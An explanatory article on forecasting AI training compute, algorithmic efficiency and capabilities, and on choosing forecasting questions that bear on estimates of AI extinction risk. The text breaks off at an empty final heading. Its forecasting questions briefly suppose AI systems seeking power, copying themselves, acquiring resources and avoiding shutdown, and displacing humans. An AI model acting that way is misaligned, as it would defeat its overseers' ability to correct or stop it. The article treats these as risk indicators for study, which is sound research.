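# Forecasting AI compute, data and capabilities, and using the forecasts to estimate AI risk

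## What the narrow questions are and how they lead to a risk estimate

AI forecasters make numerical estimates of how much computing power developers will use to train AI systems, how much data they will have, what the systems will be able to do, and when. These forecasts can help estimate the risk from AI. Some researchers think that sufficiently capable AI could kill people on a very large scale or leave humans permanently without control over their own affairs. To decide on precautions, governments and companies need to know roughly how likely this is and how soon it could happen.

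Forecasters usually estimate the risk of harm from AI by first answering narrower questions about chips, training runs or test scores, and then reasoning from the answers.

### Why the direct question is hard

Forecasters must define "AI catastrophe" before they can estimate how likely one is. In *Conditional Trees*, for example, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked about extinction, which they defined as the world population falling below 5,000 at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. Forecasters also need evidence to base an estimate on. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of rare large asteroid impacts from the thousands of small ones they have seen, because they can model how frequency falls with size. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too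 unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that AI catastrophe offers neither a record of similar cases nor a theory to calculate from.

The rest is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade one another. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Using historical parallels does not narrow the range much. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried several and got starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on which parallels he used and how he combined them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a more basic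 difficulty, which is that forecasters can assign a probability only to an event that somebody can describe, and nobody has yet imagined some of the harms that advanced AI might do.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on such estimates. The spread of answers is a good reason not to trust any single one-step estimate, but some parts of the question may still be easier to answer than others.

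One narrow question is "How large will the largest training run be in 2028?" A training run is the computation that produces a model, and researchers have data on the size of past runs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects such data, finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After 2028, researchers can look up or estimate the answer. Companies often keep the figures private, so the estimate may be rough, but it will probably be good enough to show whether a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

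### The chain from chips to harm

The narrow questions form a chain. The first questions are about inputs, which are chips, the money to buy and run them, and training data. Inputs and better methods together determine effective compute, roughly the amount of useful training that developers can do. More effective compute makes models more capable. Some capabilities may be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out AI research without people, so the next question is when models will have them. The last questions are how likely harm is to follow and how large it would be.

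Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates most of this chain. The user sets growth rates for training investment and for chip performance per dollar, and the program calculates how many operations a developer could afford in a given year. It then adjusts for better algorithms and compares the result with an estimate of what transformative AI would require, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It outputs a year-by-year probability that someone trains such a system, but does not estimate the harm that could follow.

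Measurement is firmest for the first questions, which are about computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) uses chip sales figures to estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Measurement first becomes seriously weaker at a middle question, when AI will automate AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, built a deliberately simple model to forecast this. The two main uncertainties in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute translates into the automation of real tasks.

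The last step, to the risk estimate itself, depends almost entirely on judgement. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute would triple in pace before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the participants assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the medians were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. The participants also forecast extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. For every one of these, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Eighteen people are a small sample, but a separate project found a similar pattern. In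 *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median pair of sceptic and worried expert differed by 22.7 percentage points on the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, and one of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

Suppose a forecaster estimates a 60% chance that a dangerous capability arrives by 2035, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 3% risk of catastrophe. Perfect knowledge of chips and algorithms could raise the 60% to at most 100%, which would raise the risk estimate to 5%. Keeping the 60% but changing the 5% to 50% would raise the estimate to 30%.

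Splitting the question also introduces errors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a probability to each of a series of premises and multiplies them. Carlsmith warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to make the product too low. But a forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many things must all go wrong. Carlsmith treats his product as a lower bound, because catastrophe could also happen without all his premises holding, and puts his overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, which matters most when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculation gives one in a billion but the argument has a one in a thousand chance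 of being wrong, the calculated figure is a poor guide to the actual risk.

### Compute, algorithms and how they multiply

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers by a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Researchers estimate it either by counting the operations in the model's design or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis, applies both methods to AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the current wave of neural-network research in 2012. Two chips, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second, ran for about five and a half days at an assumed 33% of capacity, which comes to roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Direct counting gives nearly the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's language model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26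 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

A scaling law connects compute to results. It is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, N the number of adjustable values in the model and D the quantity of training data. Researchers fit the other terms to runs they have already done. Error falls smoothly as N and D grow, but never below L₀. The law predicts how well a model guesses the next piece of text. What the model can then do for a chemist or a programmer is a separate matter, and much of the uncertainty in the middle of the chain comes from that gap.

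Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained newer image classifiers until they matched AlexNet's accuracy, and found that by 2019 the job took 44 times less compute than in 2012. In practice the term also covers gains from better training data, which may account for most of the total. Effective compute puts the two kinds of growth together:

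effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain

The gain is measured from a reference date. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need half the compute for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Because the quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If training compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, effective compute grows by 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year, or 12x. Adding the raw multiples would wrongly give 7x a year, or 49x after two years instead of 144x. For the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in compute by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Logarithms also give each factor's share of progress. *Recent and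 forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts compute growth at 4.5x a year and software at 6.3x, so software accounts for 55% of progress.

The efficiency gain in the identity depends on which test defines "the same capability", and it can also depend on scale. In experiments that Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews, replacing an older network design with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16, so no single multiplier describes the improvement. The 3x in the worked example is a conventional figure based on data up to 2023. The Epoch review's best guess is about 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. If compute grows 4x a year, that interval implies that effective compute grows 8x to 200x a year.

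### How forecasters state and score their answers

Forecasters usually predict a quantity by giving a median and an interval. They think the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and they expect a 90% interval to contain it nine times in ten. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), for example, predicts how many new models each year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and its median for 2025 to 2028 is 14 to 16. Forecasters usually predict an event by giving the probability that it will happen by a certain date. One author at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI timelines, gives a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035 for an Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather give up its human software engineers than AI help with coding. His median date is therefore before 2030, and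 he leaves a 20% chance that it will arrive after January 2035 or never.

Scores compare such forecasts with what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't. If she believes 80%, she can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 80%, and 0.20 by saying either 100% or 60%. Her expected score is best when she reports the probability she believes. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same property but penalizes misplaced certainty more harshly. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. For intervals, the simplest check is to count how many contained the true value, and then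 to prefer the narrower ones.

Scoring forecasters on their past predictions works poorly for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. A good record of forecasting training runs or elections is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of extinction from a one-in-a-million risk.

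### Four ways of getting a forecast

The easiest method is to extend a trend. If a quantity has been growing 5x a year, the forecaster projects 25x growth over two years, without having to explain why it grows. OpenAI warned in a 2018 analysis that forecasters cannot tell from a past trend how long it will continue.

Analysing constraints means looking for whatever will end the trend. Training runs of frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, and Epoch AI finds economic reasons not to let one run beyond about nine months. If the trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). They would then lose the source of about a third of past growth in training compute. People often work around constraints, and developers could respond to this one by buying more chips. The world's chip production is harder to work around. According to Epoch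 AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, top developers' compute has been able to grow faster than the world's total stock because they hold only part of it, but as their share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes.

A forecaster who wants to know what happens if conditions change has to build a model. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled the length of task that AI can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms, and assumed that spending on compute also improves algorithms. This lets them estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay capabilities, which they could not do by extending a line through past data. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, which rule out runaway software self-improvement without more hardware, so the model can't be used to estimate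 how likely that is.

When data and theory are not enough to answer a question, researchers ask people for forecasts through surveys, tournaments and forecasting platforms. They now ask AI systems too, and the platform Metaculus runs a series of contests to measure how well AI systems forecast. Researchers can collect forecasts on any question, even one on which nobody has useful evidence, and averaging many forecasts does not remove a bias that the forecasters share.

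Most serious forecasts combine these methods. The AI Futures Project's model extrapolates trends, but its authors choose many of the settings by judgement and then adjust the output. For the author quoted above, the model gave 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered both.

### From one chart to public databases

Systematic measurement of training compute is recent. In May 2018 OpenAI published a chart of 15 systems showing that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a rise of more than 300,000-fold. Three years later Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected data on 123 systems and found a doubling time of about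 six months since 2010, and about ten months among a separate group of very large models that appeared from late 2015. In their view, the earlier studies had too few data points and had fitted one line to two separate trends. Epoch AI's public database, described in *AI scaling*, now covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI also tracks who buys and owns AI chips and, since *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), what the largest developers use them for. Some forecasts of AI capabilities are now updated regularly too. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its dates every quarter, and in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) one author's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 after three months of new evidence.

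## Choosing and wording the questions

Forecasters could ask thousands of narrow questions about AI, but most of the answers would hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk. A forecaster can judge whether a question is worth asking by estimating how likely the event is and what her estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

### Calculating the value of a question

The value of information is how much, on average, learning the answer to one question would change a forecast on another. U is the outcome that matters, such as extinction caused by AI before 2100, and C is the indicator, a nearer event. The forecaster starts with the probability P(U) and, after learning whether C happened, moves to P(U|C), the probability of U given that C happened, or to P(U|not C).

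The Forecasting Research Institute measures the size of each move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a move from an old probability p to a new probability q, it is

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The value of the indicator is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by their probabilities:

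value = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

McCaslin and colleagues interpret the result as the improvement in logarithmic score on U that the forecaster can expect from learning about C.

Suppose she puts the risk at 5% and the chance of the indicator at 20%. If the indicator occurs, she will raise the risk to 13%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 3%. These numbers are consistent because 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6% + 2.4% = 5%. The move from 5% to 13% has a divergence of 0.0477, and the move from 5% to 3% has one of 0.0049. The value is therefore 0.2 × 0.0477 + 0.8 × 0.0049 = 0.0134.

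That figure is hard to interpret until she compares it with the most she could learn. Finding out for certain whether U will happen would be worth −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.1985 when p is 5%. The indicator is worth 0.0134/0.1985, or 6.8% of that maximum. The institute reports its results as this percentage because people who are already nearly certain would otherwise always seem to learn little.

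An indicator that would change the risk estimate a lot can still have very little value if it is unlikely to occur. If the chance of C were 1% instead of 20%, and C would still raise the risk to 13%, its value would fall to about 0.2% of the maximum.

Checking that the conditional estimates average back to the starting estimate also catches mistakes. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of the indicator at 20% cannot also say that the indicator would raise the risk to 10%, because 20% of 10% is already 2%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often gave impossible combinations like this at first, so their survey tested each set of answers and asked for corrections.

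### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues used the measure to test a way of finding questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, often 2030, and would raise their estimate a lot. They chose the best event, gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. The resulting chain of events and probabilities is a conditional tree.

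The people interviewed tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones. The interviewers did not ask how likely each event was and later wished they had, because nobody can calculate a value without that probability.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each one. They later spent around 20 minutes each on 13 of the questions, and also rated 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

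The comparison somewhat favours the interview questions, because users of forecasting sites pick questions that interest them and the sites do not try to find good indicators of extinction. The researchers had also filtered their own questions, mostly for high value, before the longer survey. Even so, the average interview question resolving in 2030 had only about 1.2% of the maximum value.

The table gives the average value of some of the questions as a percentage of the maximum. The superforecasters in the study were sceptics, with an average risk estimate of 0.25%. The average estimate among the experts who rated questions was 17%.

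| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
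| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| No AI is both highly capable and, by several tests, aligned with human intentions | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A machine outscores graduate students in a broad exam | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The United States legally limits computing capacity | 2050 | 0.13% | not asked |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about visible harm. The experts cared more about whether anyone had aligned a capable system, and they found questions about 2040 to 2070 much more informative than questions about 2030 (on average, 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63%).

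No single score deserves much trust. One superforecaster gave the "shut out" event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters' scores must have averaged only about 0.5%. The ratings also changed a lot when the same people spent more time on them. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the one-minute and 20-minute values was 0.03. All the superforecasters whose quick ratings survive had valued the revenue question at zero, but two months later it came second among the 2030 questions. Only four to six experts answered each question, and no difference between two questions was statistically significant in either group.

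Compute questions seem to have done badly. Interviewees suggested several, including whether the ten fastest supercomputers would become 100 times faster in a year, whether progress in AI chips would slow to a doubling every five years, and whether the most expensive training run would reach 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP by 2030. None of them passed the first filter, so they were not rated carefully. Of the 23 questions that the superforecasters did rate carefully, the closest to a compute question was the one about American legal limits, which ranked 17th.

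These ratings all concern extinction by 2100, the last step in the chain from chips to harm. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will automate research has a different U, and she could learn much more about it from the size of training runs. She should calculate each question's value for the next step in her own argument as well as for the final risk.

### Looking for questions that would settle a disagreement

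Two people who disagree can look for questions whose answers would bring them closer together. Ideally, they disagree about how likely an event is but would interpret it the same way if it happened. For example, one person might expect AI to be improving its own code by 2030 and the other might not, while both think this would be very dangerous. By 2030, they should largely agree.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues searched for such questions in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants read, argued online, and met in pairs on video calls where each summarized the other's views. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance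 of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six experts who lowered their estimates credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI, not the sceptics' arguments.

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. To rank the questions, the researchers calculated each one's value of discrimination, which is how much two people's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they learn the answer. The researchers measured disagreement with the same divergence as before. If the two people gave the event different probabilities, the researchers used a compromise between the two numbers.

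One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would make them more worried. The experts would become less worried if several more years of progress passed without one. Even this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair.

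The groups mostly wanted to know different things. The worried experts learned most from questions about alignment and alignment research, and the sceptics from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power. Neither group learned much from questions about AI's near-term economic effects or about progress in many of its capabilities. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk by 2030.

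The effect is small partly because a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to her estimate ever reaching 1%, so no question can be expected to move her far. The effect may also be small because the two sides picture different events for the same "yes" answer. Asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried participant may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a harmless incident that meets the criteria. The researchers also did not ask about combinations of events, and several surprises together might change minds more than any one of them.

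In other answers, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried experts gave 88%. A question about whether such AI will exist by then would not separate the two groups. They differed much more on when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median answer of 2045 among the worried experts and 2450 among the sceptics. Their disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists and before it displaces humans, so a better question might be about that period.

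Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024) summarized the project in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, and a reader, Ryan Greenblatt, objected to the wording of the second question. He asked whether AI has displaced humans if people follow AI advisers that truly represent their interests, or if they gradually turn themselves into AIs. Some of the 405-year gap may come from participants disagreeing about whether such cases count as displacement.

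### When splitting a question helps

Psychologists have tested whether dividing a problem into parts improves estimates, using quantities with known answers. In 1975 Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon gave some people whole estimation problems and gave others the same problems in pieces. The people who worked from pieces did better, especially on problems they knew little about. *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that splitting a quantity into factors and multiplying them helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates worse on other problems. In a 1993 experiment, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin asked people for full probability distributions instead of single figures, and splitting did not make these more accurate or better calibrated.

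Splitting a question into parts can compound the errors in each part. If someone's estimates of three factors are each twice the true value, their product is eight times too high. Splitting helps when people know the parts much better than the whole, or when their errors are likely to cancel. It is likely to help with estimating the size of a future training run, because few people could guess such an enormous number directly, and there are records of chip counts, chip speeds and training times. It is unlikely to help with the probability of catastrophe, because forecasters usually know no more about the separate steps than about the whole.

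Splitting a question can also distort probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to give too low an estimate, as Carlsmith warned. Listing the ways something could happen tends to raise the estimate. When Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked people for the probability that a death was from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%.

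Something similar may have happened in the conditional-trees project. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of extinction under each of the sixteen combinations of four events, such as power-seeking by an AI and an AI disaster with a million deaths. Their combined answers implied a risk of 0.94%, compared with an average of 0.25% in the main survey some months earlier. Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates about fourfold. News about AI in those months could explain the change, but so could imagining sixteen futures in detail.

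A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the whole directly before she looks at the parts. If that estimate differs widely from the one she builds from the parts, she has to work out which she believes and why.

### Turning an idea into a question with an answer

To turn an expert's interview statement, such as "AI doubles the rate of economic growth", into a forecasting question, someone has to decide whose growth to count, how to measure it, and what deadline to set. The question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute drafted several versions of each idea. For each version, they imagined cases where the answer would be "yes" even though the expert's event had not happened, and cases where it would be "no" even though the event had happened. They also considered how practical it would be to settle the question and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind.

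The finished questions still lost some of the experts' meaning. The one about economic growth requires the American or European economy to become 15% larger than in any earlier year. The American economy normally grows by 2% or 3% a year, so growth could double, as the expert described, and the answer would still be "no". Another expert's idea about AI directing the actions of tens of thousands of people had a date of 2037, but the finished question ran to 2050.

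A threshold is easier to judge when it comes with a known case for comparison. One way to meet the criteria in the question about AI systems shutting people out is for the systems to stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from voting in a national election. The writers noted that laws against voting by convicted felons already exclude about 2.5% of voting-age Americans, so a forecaster can see that 5% would be a large change. They also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with a nearly certain answer, because such questions have almost no value of information. Joining two conditions with "and" makes the event more specific but less likely, and joining them with "or" does the reverse.

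The choice of who or what settles a question affects what forecasters are predicting. One of the site's questions asks whether OpenAI will announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The company's own statement settles the question, so forecasters are predicting an announcement, which is easier to check than a solution but less informative. The question about deep-learning revenue resolves as "yes" if any one of four market-research firms reports the required growth, so the highest figure decides the answer. Some questions can only be settled by judgement. For the question of whether a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI will exist by 2030, the question writers chose Joe Carlsmith, who had defined the term, as the judge and named a panel to replace him if he was unavailable. Every question needs a backup judge or source,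 because over ten years organizations close and databases are discontinued.

**Undisclosed data.** Developers often do not publish how much compute they used. A question about the true figure may never have an answer, and if it resolves to "no" by default, secrecy gives the same result as slow growth. The usual solution is to ask what a named outside group will estimate. One of the institute's questions about spending on compute uses a report from Epoch AI, or a comparable one if Epoch AI stops producing it. Forecasters then have to allow for errors in the estimates and for models whose compute the group cannot estimate.

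A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, so it can't measure further progress once models solve nearly all of them. The question about aligned AI in 2070 requires an average of 90% on a test covering 57 subjects. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%. By 2024 leading models scored around 90%, so that part of the question is now of little use for forecasting the next four decades. If the threshold is very close to 100%, even a perfect model could fall short, because it will lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. Question writers can choose a test on which the best current score is low, combine several tests, or name in advance a panel that will choose a harder test later.

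The terms in a forecasting question can change meaning. "The largest training run" once meant a single long computation in which a model learned to predict text. Developers now often follow it with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. They may also use a great deal of compute to have other models write training material, and build several products on one base model. The answer can change considerably depending on whether these count. "Largest" is also vague. One of the institute's compute questions is about the most expensive run and another is about the model with the most parameters, and neither necessarily used the most FLOP in training.

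**Direction.** It may be unclear whether an event would raise or lower the risk. People in the field call an early AI accident a "warning shot", since it might frighten governments into acting. A reader of McCaslin and colleagues' online summary was surprised that the experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot. A member of the team replied that few experts had answered, and that the question was about people losing access to money or voting, which might not provoke much of a reaction. In the project with sceptics and worried experts, the worried group's estimate would have fallen if there had been escalating accidents with many deaths or heavy damage. The question about a million deaths avoids this ambiguity because its conditions include an ineffective response.

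### One bad question rewritten

Take the question "Will the largest training run in 2028 be ten times bigger than today's?" It leaves open what counts as a run and what "bigger" measures. "Today's" refers to a different figure for everyone who reads it later, and nobody has the job of deciding the answer. A better version fixes all of these:

> On 1 July 2029, will Epoch AI's public database give a central estimate of at least 5 × 10^27 FLOP for the training compute of any model first released in 2028? Training compute includes reinforcement learning and all other training of that model and of the base model it was built on. It excludes failed runs, experiments, and the compute used by other models to generate training material. If the database has closed or counts compute differently, the median estimate of three researchers named in advance will be used instead. If no 2028 model from the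 five developers listed below has an estimate, the question is void.

The threshold is ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, so new models do not change it. The six months after the end of 2028 give Epoch AI time to study models released late that year. Voiding the question when there are no estimates prevents secrecy from counting as a "no". The answer could still be wrong if Epoch AI can estimate only the smaller models.

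A yes/no question also loses information, because runs of 6 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^28 FLOP would both count as "yes". If the forecaster wants to use the answer in a model of AI progress, she should keep the same definitions and ask for a median and a 90% interval for the highest compute estimate in the database. If she wants to know whether the answer bears on the risk, she can keep the threshold and ask people what they would believe about the risk after a "yes" and after a "no".

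## Forecasting training compute

Most forecasters of training compute extend the trend in past runs and then check whether developers will have enough power, chips and money to continue it. Others project the world's total AI compute and divide it among companies or models.

### Estimating a past run

For a language model, the standard estimate is

training compute = 6 × N × D

where N and D are the model size and training data of the scaling law, counted in parameters (adjustable values) and tokens (words or parts of words). Predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

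Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware method, which OpenAI also applied to AlexNet, uses

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × time

Meta used 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so in 72 days (6.2 million seconds) the chips could have performed 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If they used 40% of that capacity, a common assumption for utilization, they would have performed 4.0 × 10^25, about a tenth more than the first method gives.

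An estimate of a model's training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two. An H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and outsiders may not know which the developer used. Some developers also count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two.

Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has the inputs, because utilization is usually a guess. If it can't use either formula, it may estimate compute from the cost of the run or the model's test scores. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists the 90% intervals for Epoch AI's estimates. They extend a factor of 3 either way when a reliable source gives technical details, a factor of 10 when the details come from something like a leak, and a factor of 31 when the figure is a best guess.

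### The largest known run and the growth rate

As of early December 2026, the largest known training run is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. At 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% utilization, 100,000 chips would need about 109 days, which is a plausible length for a training run. The article also describes the 100,000 as server racks. Each rack of that type holds 72 chips, so a forecaster who took this literally would overestimate the hardware 72-fold.

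Researchers estimate the growth rate of training compute by plotting the logarithm of each run's compute against the model's release date and fitting a straight line. A slope of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year means compute grows about 5x a year. They can get a 90% interval by drawing many random samples from the same list of models, refitting the line to each, and taking the range that contains the middle 90% of slopes. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, defined as those among the five largest at release, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. For all notable AI models since 2010, the rate is 4.3x a year.

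The interval between 4x and 6x annual growth widens as it compounds. Over four years, training compute would grow 256-fold at the low end and 1,296-fold at the high end.

Compute for the largest known run has grown more slowly. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) gives 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Compute rose 45-fold from GPT-4 to Astra, or 3.0x a year. This rate rests on only two estimates, and if the one for Astra is wrong by a factor of three, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.2x to 4.1x. But the record had also less than doubled in the 14 months since xAI released Grok 4. Growth may have slowed, or developers may have stopped disclosing enough about their largest runs. Either way, 4x a year seems a safer assumption than 5x for a projection that starts from Astra.

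### Where the growth comes from

Astra's training run used about 23 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B's. OpenAI had at least six times as many chips, and each was about 2.5 times as fast. Together these account for a factor of 16. The remaining factor of 1.5 would come from a longer run, better utilization or 8-bit arithmetic, and it also includes any errors in the other figures.

Researchers can break down the growth in compute across many training runs in several ways. According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5x a year and performance per dollar has risen 1.49x, which implies that compute has grown 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2x a year. Another estimate starts from the electrical power that the largest runs draw, which has grown 2.2x a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips has grown 1.4x a year, according to Epoch AI, and run length has also grown 1.4x, so compute has grown 2.2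 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 4.3x a year by this method. The number of chips has probably grown a little more slowly than power, because newer chips each draw more electricity.

The limit of about nine months on run length comes from a trade-off. A developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date can train for longer by starting earlier, but only with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length T is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

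The limit depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve 10x a year, which is the best guess in Epoch AI's more recent review, the same formula gives a limit of 4.6 months. Astra's run would have lasted about 3.6 months by the estimate above, so training runs could stop getting longer within a year.

### A projection to 2030

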